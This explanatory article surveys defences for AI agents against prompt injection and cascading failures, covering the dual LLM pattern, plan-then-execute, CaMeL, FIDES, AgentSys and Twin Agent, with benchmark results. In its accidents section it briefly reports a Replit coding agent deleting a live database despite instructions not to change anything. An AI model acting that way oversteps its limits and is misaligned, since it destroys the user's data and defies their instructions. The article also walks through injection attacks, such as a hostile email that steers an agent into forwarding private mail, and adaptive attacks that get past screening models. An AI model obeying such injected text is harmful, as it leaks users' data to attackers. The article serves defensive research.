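# Separating the parts of an AI agent and checking what passes between them, as a defence against cascading failures

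## What is an AI agent made of, and how does an attack on one part reach the others?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads email, runs code or sends a payment. Many agents also have long-term memory, which is text they save in one session and read in a later one. Some also pass work to other agents. An attacker who takes over one of these parts may be able to use its connections to reach the others. A cascading failure is a fault or compromise in one part that causes failures in others connected to it.

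Two defences aim to limit the spread of an attack. Segmentation divides a system into parts with separate data and permissions, joined only by defined channels. Validation checks data, using rules or judgement, before a component may use it or send it on. Both ideas are decades older than language models, but they are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software, mainly because of the way a model takes in text.

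### The agent loop

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, lists the parts of an agent in its threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025). An application connects the parts, one or more language models do the reasoning, tools and outside services carry out tasks, and a store keeps the long-term memory. Developers could build these as separate components, but OWASP notes that most deployments put them inside a single piece of software. Developers therefore have to add segmentation themselves.

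Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, describe the loop that drives these parts:

1. The application sends the model its context, which is all the text the model sees at that step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any earlier messages and tool results, and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces text. This is either a reply to the user or a tool request, which names a tool and the arguments to give it.
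3. Ordinary software parses a tool request and runs the tool. The model runs nothing itself, and the application is free to refuse.
4. The application adds the tool's result to the context and goes back to the first step, until the model gives a final reply.

Conventional code handles the last two steps, so it can block a call or withhold a result regardless of what the model outputs. Many of the defences against cascading failure rely on this.

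Costa and colleagues also write the loop down formally, and their notation for a tool is worth a look:

f : D × str* → D × str

Here D is the state of everything the tools can touch (the mailbox, the files, the calendar) and str is a piece of text. A tool takes the current state and some text arguments, and returns a new state and a text result. The text goes back to the model, and the new state persists for the next tool call. Harm can spread through either, so a defence that inspects only the text will miss a file that one tool has altered and another will later open.

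### Prompt injection

Each message in the context has a role that marks it as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Before every call to the model, the application joins all the messages into one string, in which the role markers are only more text. A sentence in an email therefore reaches the model by the same channel as a sentence from the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), with no separation at the source between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

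Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the name comes from SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a search box, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as commands. A language model has no separate channel for data.

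Developers put markers around untrusted passages and train models to ignore instructions found there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such measures, and conjectures that they always will. Nobody has proved this, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give some reason to take it seriously. They point out that researchers have worked for more than a decade to defend image classifiers against inputs designed to fool them, and still have no general solution.

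Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, argue that an agent cannot recognise a hostile instruction by what it asks for. For each of the 45 injected tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, one of them found an ordinary situation in which a real user would want the same thing done. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is theft if a stranger's document asks for it, but an account holder might request the same change as routine housekeeping. Only one person judged what counts as ordinary, and some of the scenarios are a stretch, such as forwarding a login code to "a trusted partner". Even so, the wording of a command does not reveal who had the right to give it.

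Siu and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a case of the confused deputy, Norm Hardy's 1988 name for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. They distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the user makes the forbidden request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both attacks. The distinction matters for segmentation because a barrier between the agent and outside text does not protect against a hostile user.

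### From one email to the rest of the system

Costa and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a user asks an office assistant to summarise recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. A hostile email in the inbox contains an instruction for the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

The attack starts at a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, in this case from the inbox to the model's context. Anyone who knows the user's address can write to the inbox, but only the developer and the user should give the model instructions. The mail-reading tool fetches the hostile message and the application adds it to the context. Both are working as intended, so conventional security software has no malfunction to detect.

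Another boundary lies between the model and the tool that sends mail, which uses the user's credentials. If the model follows the hostile email's instructions, it produces a well-formed request to send a message, and the tool cannot distinguish this request from one the user wanted. The tool then sends private mail to the attacker's address. This mail moves from trusted to untrusted, so stopping it requires checking what goes out as well as what comes in. FIDES, the defence that Costa and colleagues propose, labels the hostile email as untrusted and refuses to send the message for that reason.

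The example stops there, but many assistants also save notes. Suppose this one writes the hostile instruction into its long-term memory, perhaps in its notes on Project X. The text has now crossed the boundary between this session and all later ones. Next week the application loads the note into a fresh context, where it looks like the agent's own work and the email it came from is no longer present.

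Agents that share notes or messages add another boundary, the one between agents. A scheduling agent that reads the assistant's notes on Project X also reads the attacker's text. The summary the user asked for can carry the text to the manager's assistant, if the manager has one that reads incoming mail. Researchers have measured how far such messages travel between agents, and found that it depends a good deal on how the system is built.

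Security engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage a compromised component could do with its access. If the assistant can only read mail and answer its user, the worst outcome is a false summary. If it can also send mail to anyone, the attacker may obtain any message it can read. The developer cannot remove the sending tool, because the task requires it, but could restrict it to the manager's address. The attacker could still falsify the summary, but that would do much less damage than stealing the messages.

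Beurer-Kellner and colleagues turn this into a strict general rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its surroundings. They assume that the model will be fooled.

The office assistant closely resembles a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. The user only had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports about agents, lists this case, known as EchoLeak, as a demonstrated weakness. Nobody has documented harm to a customer.

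### Faults that spread without an attacker

Mistakes can spread by the same routes without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread its user or make an unnecessary tool call even when all its data are trustworthy, with consequences much like those of an attack. The office assistant might misread a date in a genuine email and save the wrong deadline, and the scheduling agent would then book meetings around it. OWASP describes a similar chain in finance, where one agent misclassifies a suspicious transaction as legitimate and the agents after it confirm that classification and act on it.

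OWASP uses the term "memory poisoning" only for attacks, but *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses it for false information that enters memory "intentionally or inadvertently".

Accidents are a substantial part of the public record. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 reports from 2022 to September 2026, and 92 of them involved no adversary, though that count includes robots and other physical machines. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 38 had no adversary, and 34 of the 38 involved real harm. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. By contrast, only 3 of the 242 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved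 real harm.

These can't be read as failure rates, because researchers publish weaknesses before they cause harm, accidents usually become public because they harmed someone, and no one knows how many agents ran without incident. (The employer of Kumar and colleagues also sells agent-security products, as they disclose.) The records do show that a defence designed only for attackers leaves out accidental failures, which have already caused people to lose data. Limits on permissions reduce the damage from both attacks and accidents. A check on where data came from stops the hostile email but lets the wrong deadline through, because the deadline came from a trusted part of the system.

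### Older ideas about separation

Segmentation in agents borrows from operating systems, network software and browsers. The most basic idea it borrows is least privilege, which means that each component should have only the access it needs to do its job. An operating system enforces this by controlling which resources a program may touch. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this rule is hard to apply to agents. An ordinary program has a fixed purpose, so a developer can write down what access it needs. An agent gets a new purpose with every request, and the only person present to set its permissions is a user who may know nothing about security. AI companies currently advise users to apply the rule by hand, by switching tools on only as they need them.

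*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) looks at personal agents that load add-on "skills". Each skill receives all of the agent's permissions when it loads, so a skill that only needs to read one setting in one file can open any other file the agent can open.

Privilege separation goes a step further and splits a single program in two. The standard example is OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to remote computers. Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman divided it into a small privileged monitor and an unprivileged process, joined by a narrow channel. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process cannot perform privileged operations and can only send requests to the monitor. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for agents, separates the part that reasons from the part that acts in the same way. *The Attack and Defense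 Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern in a family of designs that give high privilege to planning tool calls and low privilege to processing their results. It compares this split to the one between an operating system's kernel and the programs users run.

Browsers have had to run strangers' code from early on. When a user has a bank's site and an unknown site open at the same time, the browser stops scripts on one from reading the other's data. Current browsers also run different sites in separate processes. An agent's context has no such partition by default, so if an agent handles a password in one task and reads a web page in the next, the password and the page sit in the same text.

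These older designs all rely on a strict format for whatever crosses the boundary, which agents mostly lack. OpenSSH's monitor accepts a short list of request types and can reject everything else. The parts of an agent exchange prose, and no rule of English grammar separates a report that the project is two weeks late from an instruction to whichever part reads it next. A developer can put the boundary in the right place, give each side the right permissions, and still let an instruction through inside a legitimate message.

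One remedy is for the parts to avoid sending each other prose where possible. A schema, which fixes the fields and data types a message must have, can limit a message to a date or a yes or no. An attacker can then still cause a wrong answer but has no room to write an instruction. However, a project summary does not fit into such fields, and summaries are the kind of work people want agents to do.

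### How OWASP classifies the spread

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications on 9 December 2025 (*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, 2025). Three of them concern movement from one part of a system to another. Sotiropoulos, who chairs the list, briefly defines these three in a set of slides (*Agentic Security*, 2026). The slides still mark their wording as a release candidate.

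In memory and context poisoning, adversaries corrupt an agent's memory, its context or the document stores it searches. They do this to plant false knowledge or trigger some behaviour later, possibly in a different session or a different agent. The slides cite an attack on Google's Gemini in which text that entered long-term memory influenced answers weeks later.

Insecure inter-agent communication covers messages that lack encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", a check on what a message means. Attackers can then alter messages, replay old ones or redirect the agent that receives them. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description, which the other agents accept as a peer. Authentication would stop that impostor, but it would not help with the office assistant, whose messages really do come from it. Only semantic validation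 could help there, and it is much harder to build than authentication.

The entry on cascading failures describes how "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents", with each automatic action adding to the harm. In the slides' example, a monitoring agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert and follow their playbooks, and the organisation shuts down its own services.

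The evidence for these three risks is uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks on the list are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of the ten, including memory poisoning. The slides illustrate insecure communication and cascading failures only with scenarios. At the end of 2025, then, the case for worrying about spread between agents rested more on reasoning and experiment than on known damage.

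### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Much of the experimental evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It places an agent in simulated settings such as a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace and an office suite. It has 97 legitimate tasks, and 629 security cases in which the data the agent reads contain an injected instruction. The benchmark scores outcomes by the state of the simulated environment afterwards, so an attack that aims to transfer money, for example, counts as successful only if the money has moved.

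Such a test measures attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. A low attack success rate can also make a weak model look more secure than it is. Siu and colleagues note that in WASP, some agents accepted the injected task but lacked the skill to finish it.

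Siu and colleagues make the more serious criticism that benchmarks of this kind reset the context between tasks. Such benchmarks can test whether the hostile email reaches the model and whether the model then misuses the sending tool, but not what happens when the assistant saves a note on Monday and reads it back on Friday.

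## How can the model that reads untrusted text be kept apart from the one that acts?

The office assistant could leak mail because one model both read the inbox and chose what to send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that untrusted input must never trigger a consequential action, and they apply this rule to the agent's replies as well as its tool calls. A reply can contain a link that sends private data to an attacker's server when the user clicks it, or text that steers the agent later.

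They set out six design patterns that follow the rule to different degrees. None of them lets an agent do arbitrary tasks. To show the trade-offs, they worked through ten applications, from a customer service chatbot to a coding agent, and judged usefulness and security by argument rather than experiment. Other groups have since measured some of these designs.

### Choosing the actions before reading anything

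In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one or more actions from a list that the developer wrote in advance, and it never sees what those actions return. A shop's chatbot might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings, and do nothing else. An instruction hidden in an order record therefore cannot reach the model. A hostile user can still get the model to pick the wrong action, but every action on the list should be safe to run.

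However, the developer has to foresee every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that in an assistant that searches a computer's files, the pattern mostly loses the approximate searching that makes a language model useful there.

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read the results of its actions but stops those results from changing which actions it takes. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to email and a calendar to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Before reading the calendar, the model commits to two calls, one to read today's entries and one to send an email to John Doe's address. If an outsider has hidden instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, the model reads them only after the calls and the recipient are fixed, so they cannot add a call or redirect the email.

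Instructions injected into the calendar can still change the body of the email, because the model writes it after reading the calendar. John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a request, apparently from his employee, to approve a payment. The harm can be greater when the plan leaves more of the arguments open. If a harmless-looking plan specifies only finding and moving files, an injection could make the agent move sensitive files to a public network drive.

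Something also has to enforce the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to study agents with fixed plans. In one example, the plan is to look up the user's account number, read an email and show the user a summary. The plan includes no web request, but the agent still has a tool for fetching web pages, and a model that obeys a hostile email can use that tool to send out the account number.

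Dongol proves that a monitor outside the model can prevent such leaks. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. The proof holds for any plan, provided that each injection makes a single call, the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. If the monitor acts any later, the model can send data out between reading the text and losing the tools. But the rule is severe, because an agent that has read an email can no longer use the sending tool to reply.

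How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, since the contents of an inbox should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. The plan does need some flexibility, for instance when a user asks the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday and it doesn't yet know who or how many they are. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. It can write a query and chart the result, but it can't look at the result, notice that the question is still unanswered, and try again.

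### One model for each document

Under a fixed plan, one hostile document can still affect how the model interprets all the others. The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools that could do harm, and then combines the answers.

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all of the files, instructions in any of them could lead it to send other files to a stranger. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Another model then sends the files marked yes. A hostile file could still be sent to accounts, as a fake invoice could, but it cannot influence what happens to the other files.

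This works only if the model that sends the email attaches the files without reading them. If it reads them to write a covering note, the hostile text has reached a model that can send email.

The same arrangement suits any task that scores items one by one. A job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé can inflate their own score but cannot lower a rival's, and a fake product review affects only the product it is about. However, someone has to choose the scoring categories beforehand. A shopper who knows little about toasters may leave out an important category, although a model can suggest categories before it reads any reviews.

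### The dual model pattern

Map-reduce is a special case of an older, more general design. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and a piece of ordinary software.

The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may turn against the user at any moment. The software, which he calls the controller, runs the tools and keeps all untrusted text in variables. A variable is a named container, and the privileged model knows the names but not the contents. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant proceeds as follows:

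1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email and names the variable that should hold it, VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it in VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model.
4. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email, runs the quarantined model, and stores the summary in VAR2. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
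5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller puts the summary on the screen.

The privileged model organises the task without seeing the email, so nothing in the email can make it call a tool. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model. Free text must never reach the privileged model, because a hostile email can make the quarantined model repeat the attack in its output.

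An attacker can still control what goes into the variables. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a quarantined model that looks for an email address in untrusted text and a privileged model that sends a message there without seeing the address. Hostile text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model cannot detect this.

Dongol describes this gap precisely by comparing an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent has a leak if two runs with the same attacker input but different private data look different to the attacker. The agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference version. This comparison allows for intended disclosure. For example, an assistant that sends its user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting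 reveals private data by design, so a rule against all disclosure would reject it.

The dual model pattern fails this test in one of Dongol's examples. The agent reads its user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks the quarantined model to draft a reply from both, and sends the reply. In the reference version, the reply depends only on the email. A deceived quarantined model copies the notes into the reply, and the agent sends them without making any call outside its plan. Labelling the notes as private and blocking any message derived from them stops the leak, but it also blocks the legitimate reply, because that reply comes from a model that has read the notes.

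Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He worried most about its complexity, because any feature a developer adds later could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. A summary could also persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website, which separating the models would not prevent. In April 2025 he added a note that Google DeepMind had published a paper describing a potential flaw in the design and a more developed system, CaMeL.

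### Plans written as programs

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, follows what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the code-then-execute pattern. The privileged model writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads any untrusted data, and ordinary software runs it. For John Doe's schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe. An injection in the calendar cannot change the program, but it can alter the text that the quarantined model produces, so John Doe may again get a false schedule. However, the program shows where each value came from and where it goes, so CaMeL can label the data and check the labels before each tool call.

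The privileged model has to write code to parse a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applied CaMeL to groups of agents. The tool descriptions in its two benchmarks didn't specify the format of the results, and performance was poor until the researchers added a full description of each tool's output. They consider this a modest, one-off documentation task. That seems fair for a company with a settled set of tools, but less so for an agent that often has to use new ones.

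### Removing the user's message

The plan-based and dual-model designs all trust the user's message. That leaves them open to a hostile user, and to an honest one who pastes in text from an attacker's website. The context-minimisation pattern deals with this by deleting the message once the agent no longer needs it.

A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. In one defence, the model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The system then removes the customer's message from the context, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. The customer can still influence the query, but not the wording of the offer.

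Deciding how much to delete is difficult. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient. If the system deletes only the patient's message, the model's summary remains and may still contain an instruction from it. Deleting the summary too prevents this, but then the explanation cannot respond to anything the patient said. They prefer a summary in a rigid format with no open-ended answers, assuming that symptoms will fit into one.

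### AgentSys and the effect of isolation

An agent that follows a fixed plan or program can't choose its next step based on what it has just learned. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to allow that choice while keeping raw tool results away from the model in charge. Their system also let them measure how much protection comes from isolating text and how much from checking it.

A hostile instruction normally stays in an agent's context, where the model reads it again at every later step. In AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks that first appeared in the result of the first call succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for the second call and 5.88% for the third. Repeated reading probably explains part of this difference, but the tasks and attacks also differ between the groups.

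AgentSys gives each tool result to a temporary worker agent with its own context. When the main agent calls a tool, it must declare which fields it wants back, such as each colleague's name and email address, before it sees any output. The worker receives the raw result, the list of fields and a record of the tool calls so far, but not the user's request or the main agent's history. It extracts and returns the fields, and the system discards the rest.

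The barrier is looser than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that only "schema-validated" values may cross, meaning values that match the declared fields, but in the detailed design the main agent accepts anything that parses as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. A worker could therefore add fields that nobody asked for. Even a requested field, such as a name, can hold free text, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put instructions in it.

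If a worker needs a further tool that could change something, such as one that sends messages or edits files, a separate model called the validator checks whether the call fits the user's request. The validator receives that request and the record of calls, but no raw results. The record does include the arguments of earlier calls, some of which a deceived worker may have written. If the validator refuses a call, another model, the sanitizer, deletes from the tool result anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again, up to a limited number of times.

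On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, the rate was 4.25%. Wen and colleagues then took the system apart and ran AgentDojo again with some of the pieces missing:

| Version | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 62.49% | 8.62% |
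| Isolation only | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Isolation and validator, no sanitizer | 57.66% | 1.54% |
| Isolation, with every result sanitized and no validator | 50.85% | 0.18% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

Isolation alone lowered the attack success rate by about 93%, and the two checks alone lowered it by about 72%, so most of the full system's protection could come from isolation. Adding the checks to isolation lowered the rate by another 1.4 percentage points. Cleaning every result gave the lowest attack success rate, but the sanitizer also deleted information the agent needed, and utility fell by more than 12 points compared with no defence.

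The utility figures are harder to explain. Wen and colleagues attribute the full system's slight gain over the undefended agent to its shorter, cleaner context. But the isolation-only version has the same clean context, and its task completion rate was about seven points lower than the undefended agent's. They attribute the gap between the full system and the isolation-only version partly to the latter's inability to recover from contaminated results, but the runs without attacks had no contaminated results.

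AgentSys was also tested against attackers who knew its design. One handwritten attack, which tried to make workers add an extra field to their answers, raised the attack success rate to 1.43%. Another used a model to refine the injected text over many attempts and brought the rate to 2.06% overall and 6.94% on the banking tasks. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The results in the table also come from a single small model released in 2024. A newer model might resist more attacks unaided, leaving fewer for isolation or checking to stop.

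### The dispute over general-purpose agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought in 2025 that a general-purpose agent with powerful tools and free access to outside text was unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences depended on current kinds of language model. They expected better models and detectors to help, but thought these improvements would remain heuristics that a new attack could break. They advised developers to build agents for particular applications and combine several design patterns.

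Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) show in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that strict separation fails on tasks where the acting model must make decisions based on what the untrusted text says. A coding agent that doesn't know what a bug report describes must guess which of several thousand files contains the fault. A shopping agent can't judge a product without its reviews, and a scheduling agent can't arrange a meeting without knowing when the other person is free. Storing the text in a variable doesn't help, because the acting model can pass the variable along but can't reason about its contents.

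To solve this, they let the quarantined model send numbers and choices from fixed lists, such as the file and line where a bug seems to be. They had to design a separate set of messages for each of the three agents, which fits the advice to build for particular applications.

Agents have completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL in the tests so far. Wen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, and it completed 29.97% of the tasks, against 63.54% for the undefended agent. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.9% against 61.9% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The group cut CaMeL's permitted attempts from ten to three to save computing, and gives CaMeL's figure in its original paper as about 35%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in either test. Both groups were comparing CaMeL with a design of their own, and both used small models, which may be less likely to write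 a correct program in one go.

Twin Agent is the most direct attempt to secure a general-purpose agent without this loss. It pairs two nearly identical agents, an Explore Agent that reads everything but cannot act and a Safe Agent that acts but does not read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's actions so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. The two share most of their context, so the hint only needs to supply what the Safe Agent is missing. Another model screens each hint for injected instructions.

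Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on 232 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. They limited hints to 100 characters and added hidden instructions to the bug reports, telling the agent to create or delete a file. The undefended agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed 97.0% of the hidden instructions. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and followed none of the instructions. A dual model agent also followed none, but it fixed no bugs.

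That last comparison makes the older pattern look worse than it is. The dual model agent in this test blocked every message from the quarantined model, so the privileged model had to repair a fault without a description of it. Willison's version would at least have let through a category, and Jacob and colleagues' version would have let through a file and line number.

On AgentDojo, where hints could be 200 characters long, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the tasks overall and attacks succeeded in 0.1% of cases. On the Slack tasks, however, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

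The protection depends on text this short being unable to both get past the screening model and mislead the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues tested this on the bug-fixing tasks with attacks designed for Twin Agent. The attacks made the Explore Agent pass on a hostile hint every time. The screening model let at least one such hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of these (4.7% of the total) the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action. When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never succeeded again, so they attribute the 11 successes to chance. However, an attacker who can file many bug reports would need only one to succeed.

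Longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack. The test also treated the code itself as safe. The Safe Agent reads the project's files directly, so a hostile comment in one of them would bypass the hints.

Twin Agent therefore shows that a flexible agent can resist most of the known attacks at about twice the running cost, but Hu and colleagues say that it offers no formal guarantee. AgentSys, whose main agent reads free text that a worker has extracted, doesn't offer one either. Dongol's proofs don't supply the missing guarantee, because they exclude agents whose model chooses every call. Such an agent makes no plan before it reads untrusted text, so there is no reference version to compare it with. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' doubt was about guarantees, and these results don't resolve it.

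In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) support defences with guarantees but question how researchers measure their drawbacks. They accept that these defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they point out that an undefended agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone, whereas real products usually ask the user to approve consequential actions. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, can read files by itself but needs permission for other tool calls. A defence that can prove some actions safe would spare the user some of those approvals.

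They propose measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with no more than k approvals) / (total number of tasks)

TCR@0 counts only the tasks that the agent finishes without any approvals. With no limit on k, the number of approvals allowed, the measure becomes the ordinary completion rate. The paper argues that earlier work compared defended agents at k = 0 with undefended agents that in effect had unlimited approvals.

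The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES, the labelling defence from Costa and colleagues. FIDES lets the privileged model open a variable and read it, but then restricts what the agent may do. Prudentia also tells the model about these restrictions, so that it can plan around them and open variables only when it needs to. On AgentDojo, Prudentia improved on FIDES by up to 9% in tasks completed with no approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It needed no approvals on WASP, but no task in that benchmark requires the agent to base its plan on untrusted text.

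These figures assume that people approve what they should. Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests in runs without attacks and assumed the user would approve each one. Willison expected users to click "OK" as fast as possible if an assistant asked too often, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also worry about tired reviewers. Fewer requests might make people more careful, but these tests had no human reviewers.

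Prudentia also changes what the user approves. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the whole email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the agent will treat that as trusted too.

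## What can fixed rules check as data passes between components?

To prove an action safe, a defence needs rules that ordinary software can apply. A fixed rule gives the same answer however persuasive an email is, but it can check only what a developer could write down in advance. The simplest rules check the form of a message. Others check where the data came from and who will receive it.

### Checking the form of a message

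A developer can specify the type of each field in a message, the range of each number, and the allowed values for a field. For example, a payment tool might accept only amounts below a set limit and recipients from the user's saved payees. It would refuse any other request, whether the request came from an attack or a mistake.

Software can enforce a schema by checking the message after the model has written it, or by using constrained decoding to stop the model from writing a malformed one. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and constrained decoding rules out each token that would break the schema before the software picks one. If the schema allows only true or false, the model can't produce anything else, even if instructions in a hostile email would otherwise have made it write a paragraph. Costa and colleagues note that the software that runs models already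 uses this technique for tool requests, and they suggest also using it to stop a model from referring to variables that don't exist.

A well-formed message can still be false. "Friday at 3pm" is a valid time whether or not anyone proposed a meeting then, and an attacker's account number has the same format as a landlord's. A rule that allows payments only to saved payees would block the attacker's account, but it would also block the first payment to a new landlord.

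Free text is harder for fixed rules to check. An email needs a body and a calendar entry needs a title, and either can contain an instruction to the next model that reads it.

Checks on form also can't distinguish two identical requests with different origins. An address looks the same whether the user typed it or the model copied it from a hostile email. To treat the two cases differently, the software has to record where each value came from.

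### Labels for trust and for readers

Information-flow control keeps this record by labelling each piece of data and carrying the label over to everything derived from it. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics behind it in 1976, and FIDES, the Microsoft system from May 2025, applies it to agents.

FIDES uses two labels. The integrity label says whether data is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it, which for an email could be its sender and recipients. When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label in each case:

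trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". One untrusted sentence makes a whole summary untrusted. If a summary combines two emails, only people who could read both may read it.

Software can follow a value from one variable to the next in a conventional program, but not through a language model, because any part of the context may have influenced any part of the output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. Under this rule, once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, all its later actions are untrusted.

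Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method, by Siddiqui and others, which finds the messages that affected an answer and has the model generate the answer again from only those messages. The new answer then needs only the labels of those messages. FIDES could use this method, but the version in the paper doesn't.

Like the dual model pattern, FIDES hides data in variables, but only when a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context has. The privileged model sees everything else directly. The software can also label the fields of one result separately, so the model might see when an email arrived but not its body. The model can then ask to send an email to a recipient it chose from trusted data, with a body it has never read.

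### The two policies

Before a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two:

1. A consequential call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
2. A call may send data out only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, the rule is R ⊆ S.

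Following the hostile email in the office assistant's inbox would break both rules. The instruction to forward a message comes from untrusted text, and the outside address isn't one of that message's permitted readers.

The policies protect against different things, so it matters which a developer applies to each tool. With only the rule on readers, an injection can still trigger calls, but it can't send private data to anyone not already entitled to it. The rule on trust alone lets the agent send private data to a new reader if the request came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user meant it to. This exception is useful because the user's manager may not have received the emails about Project X, in which case the rule on readers alone would block the summary the user asked for.

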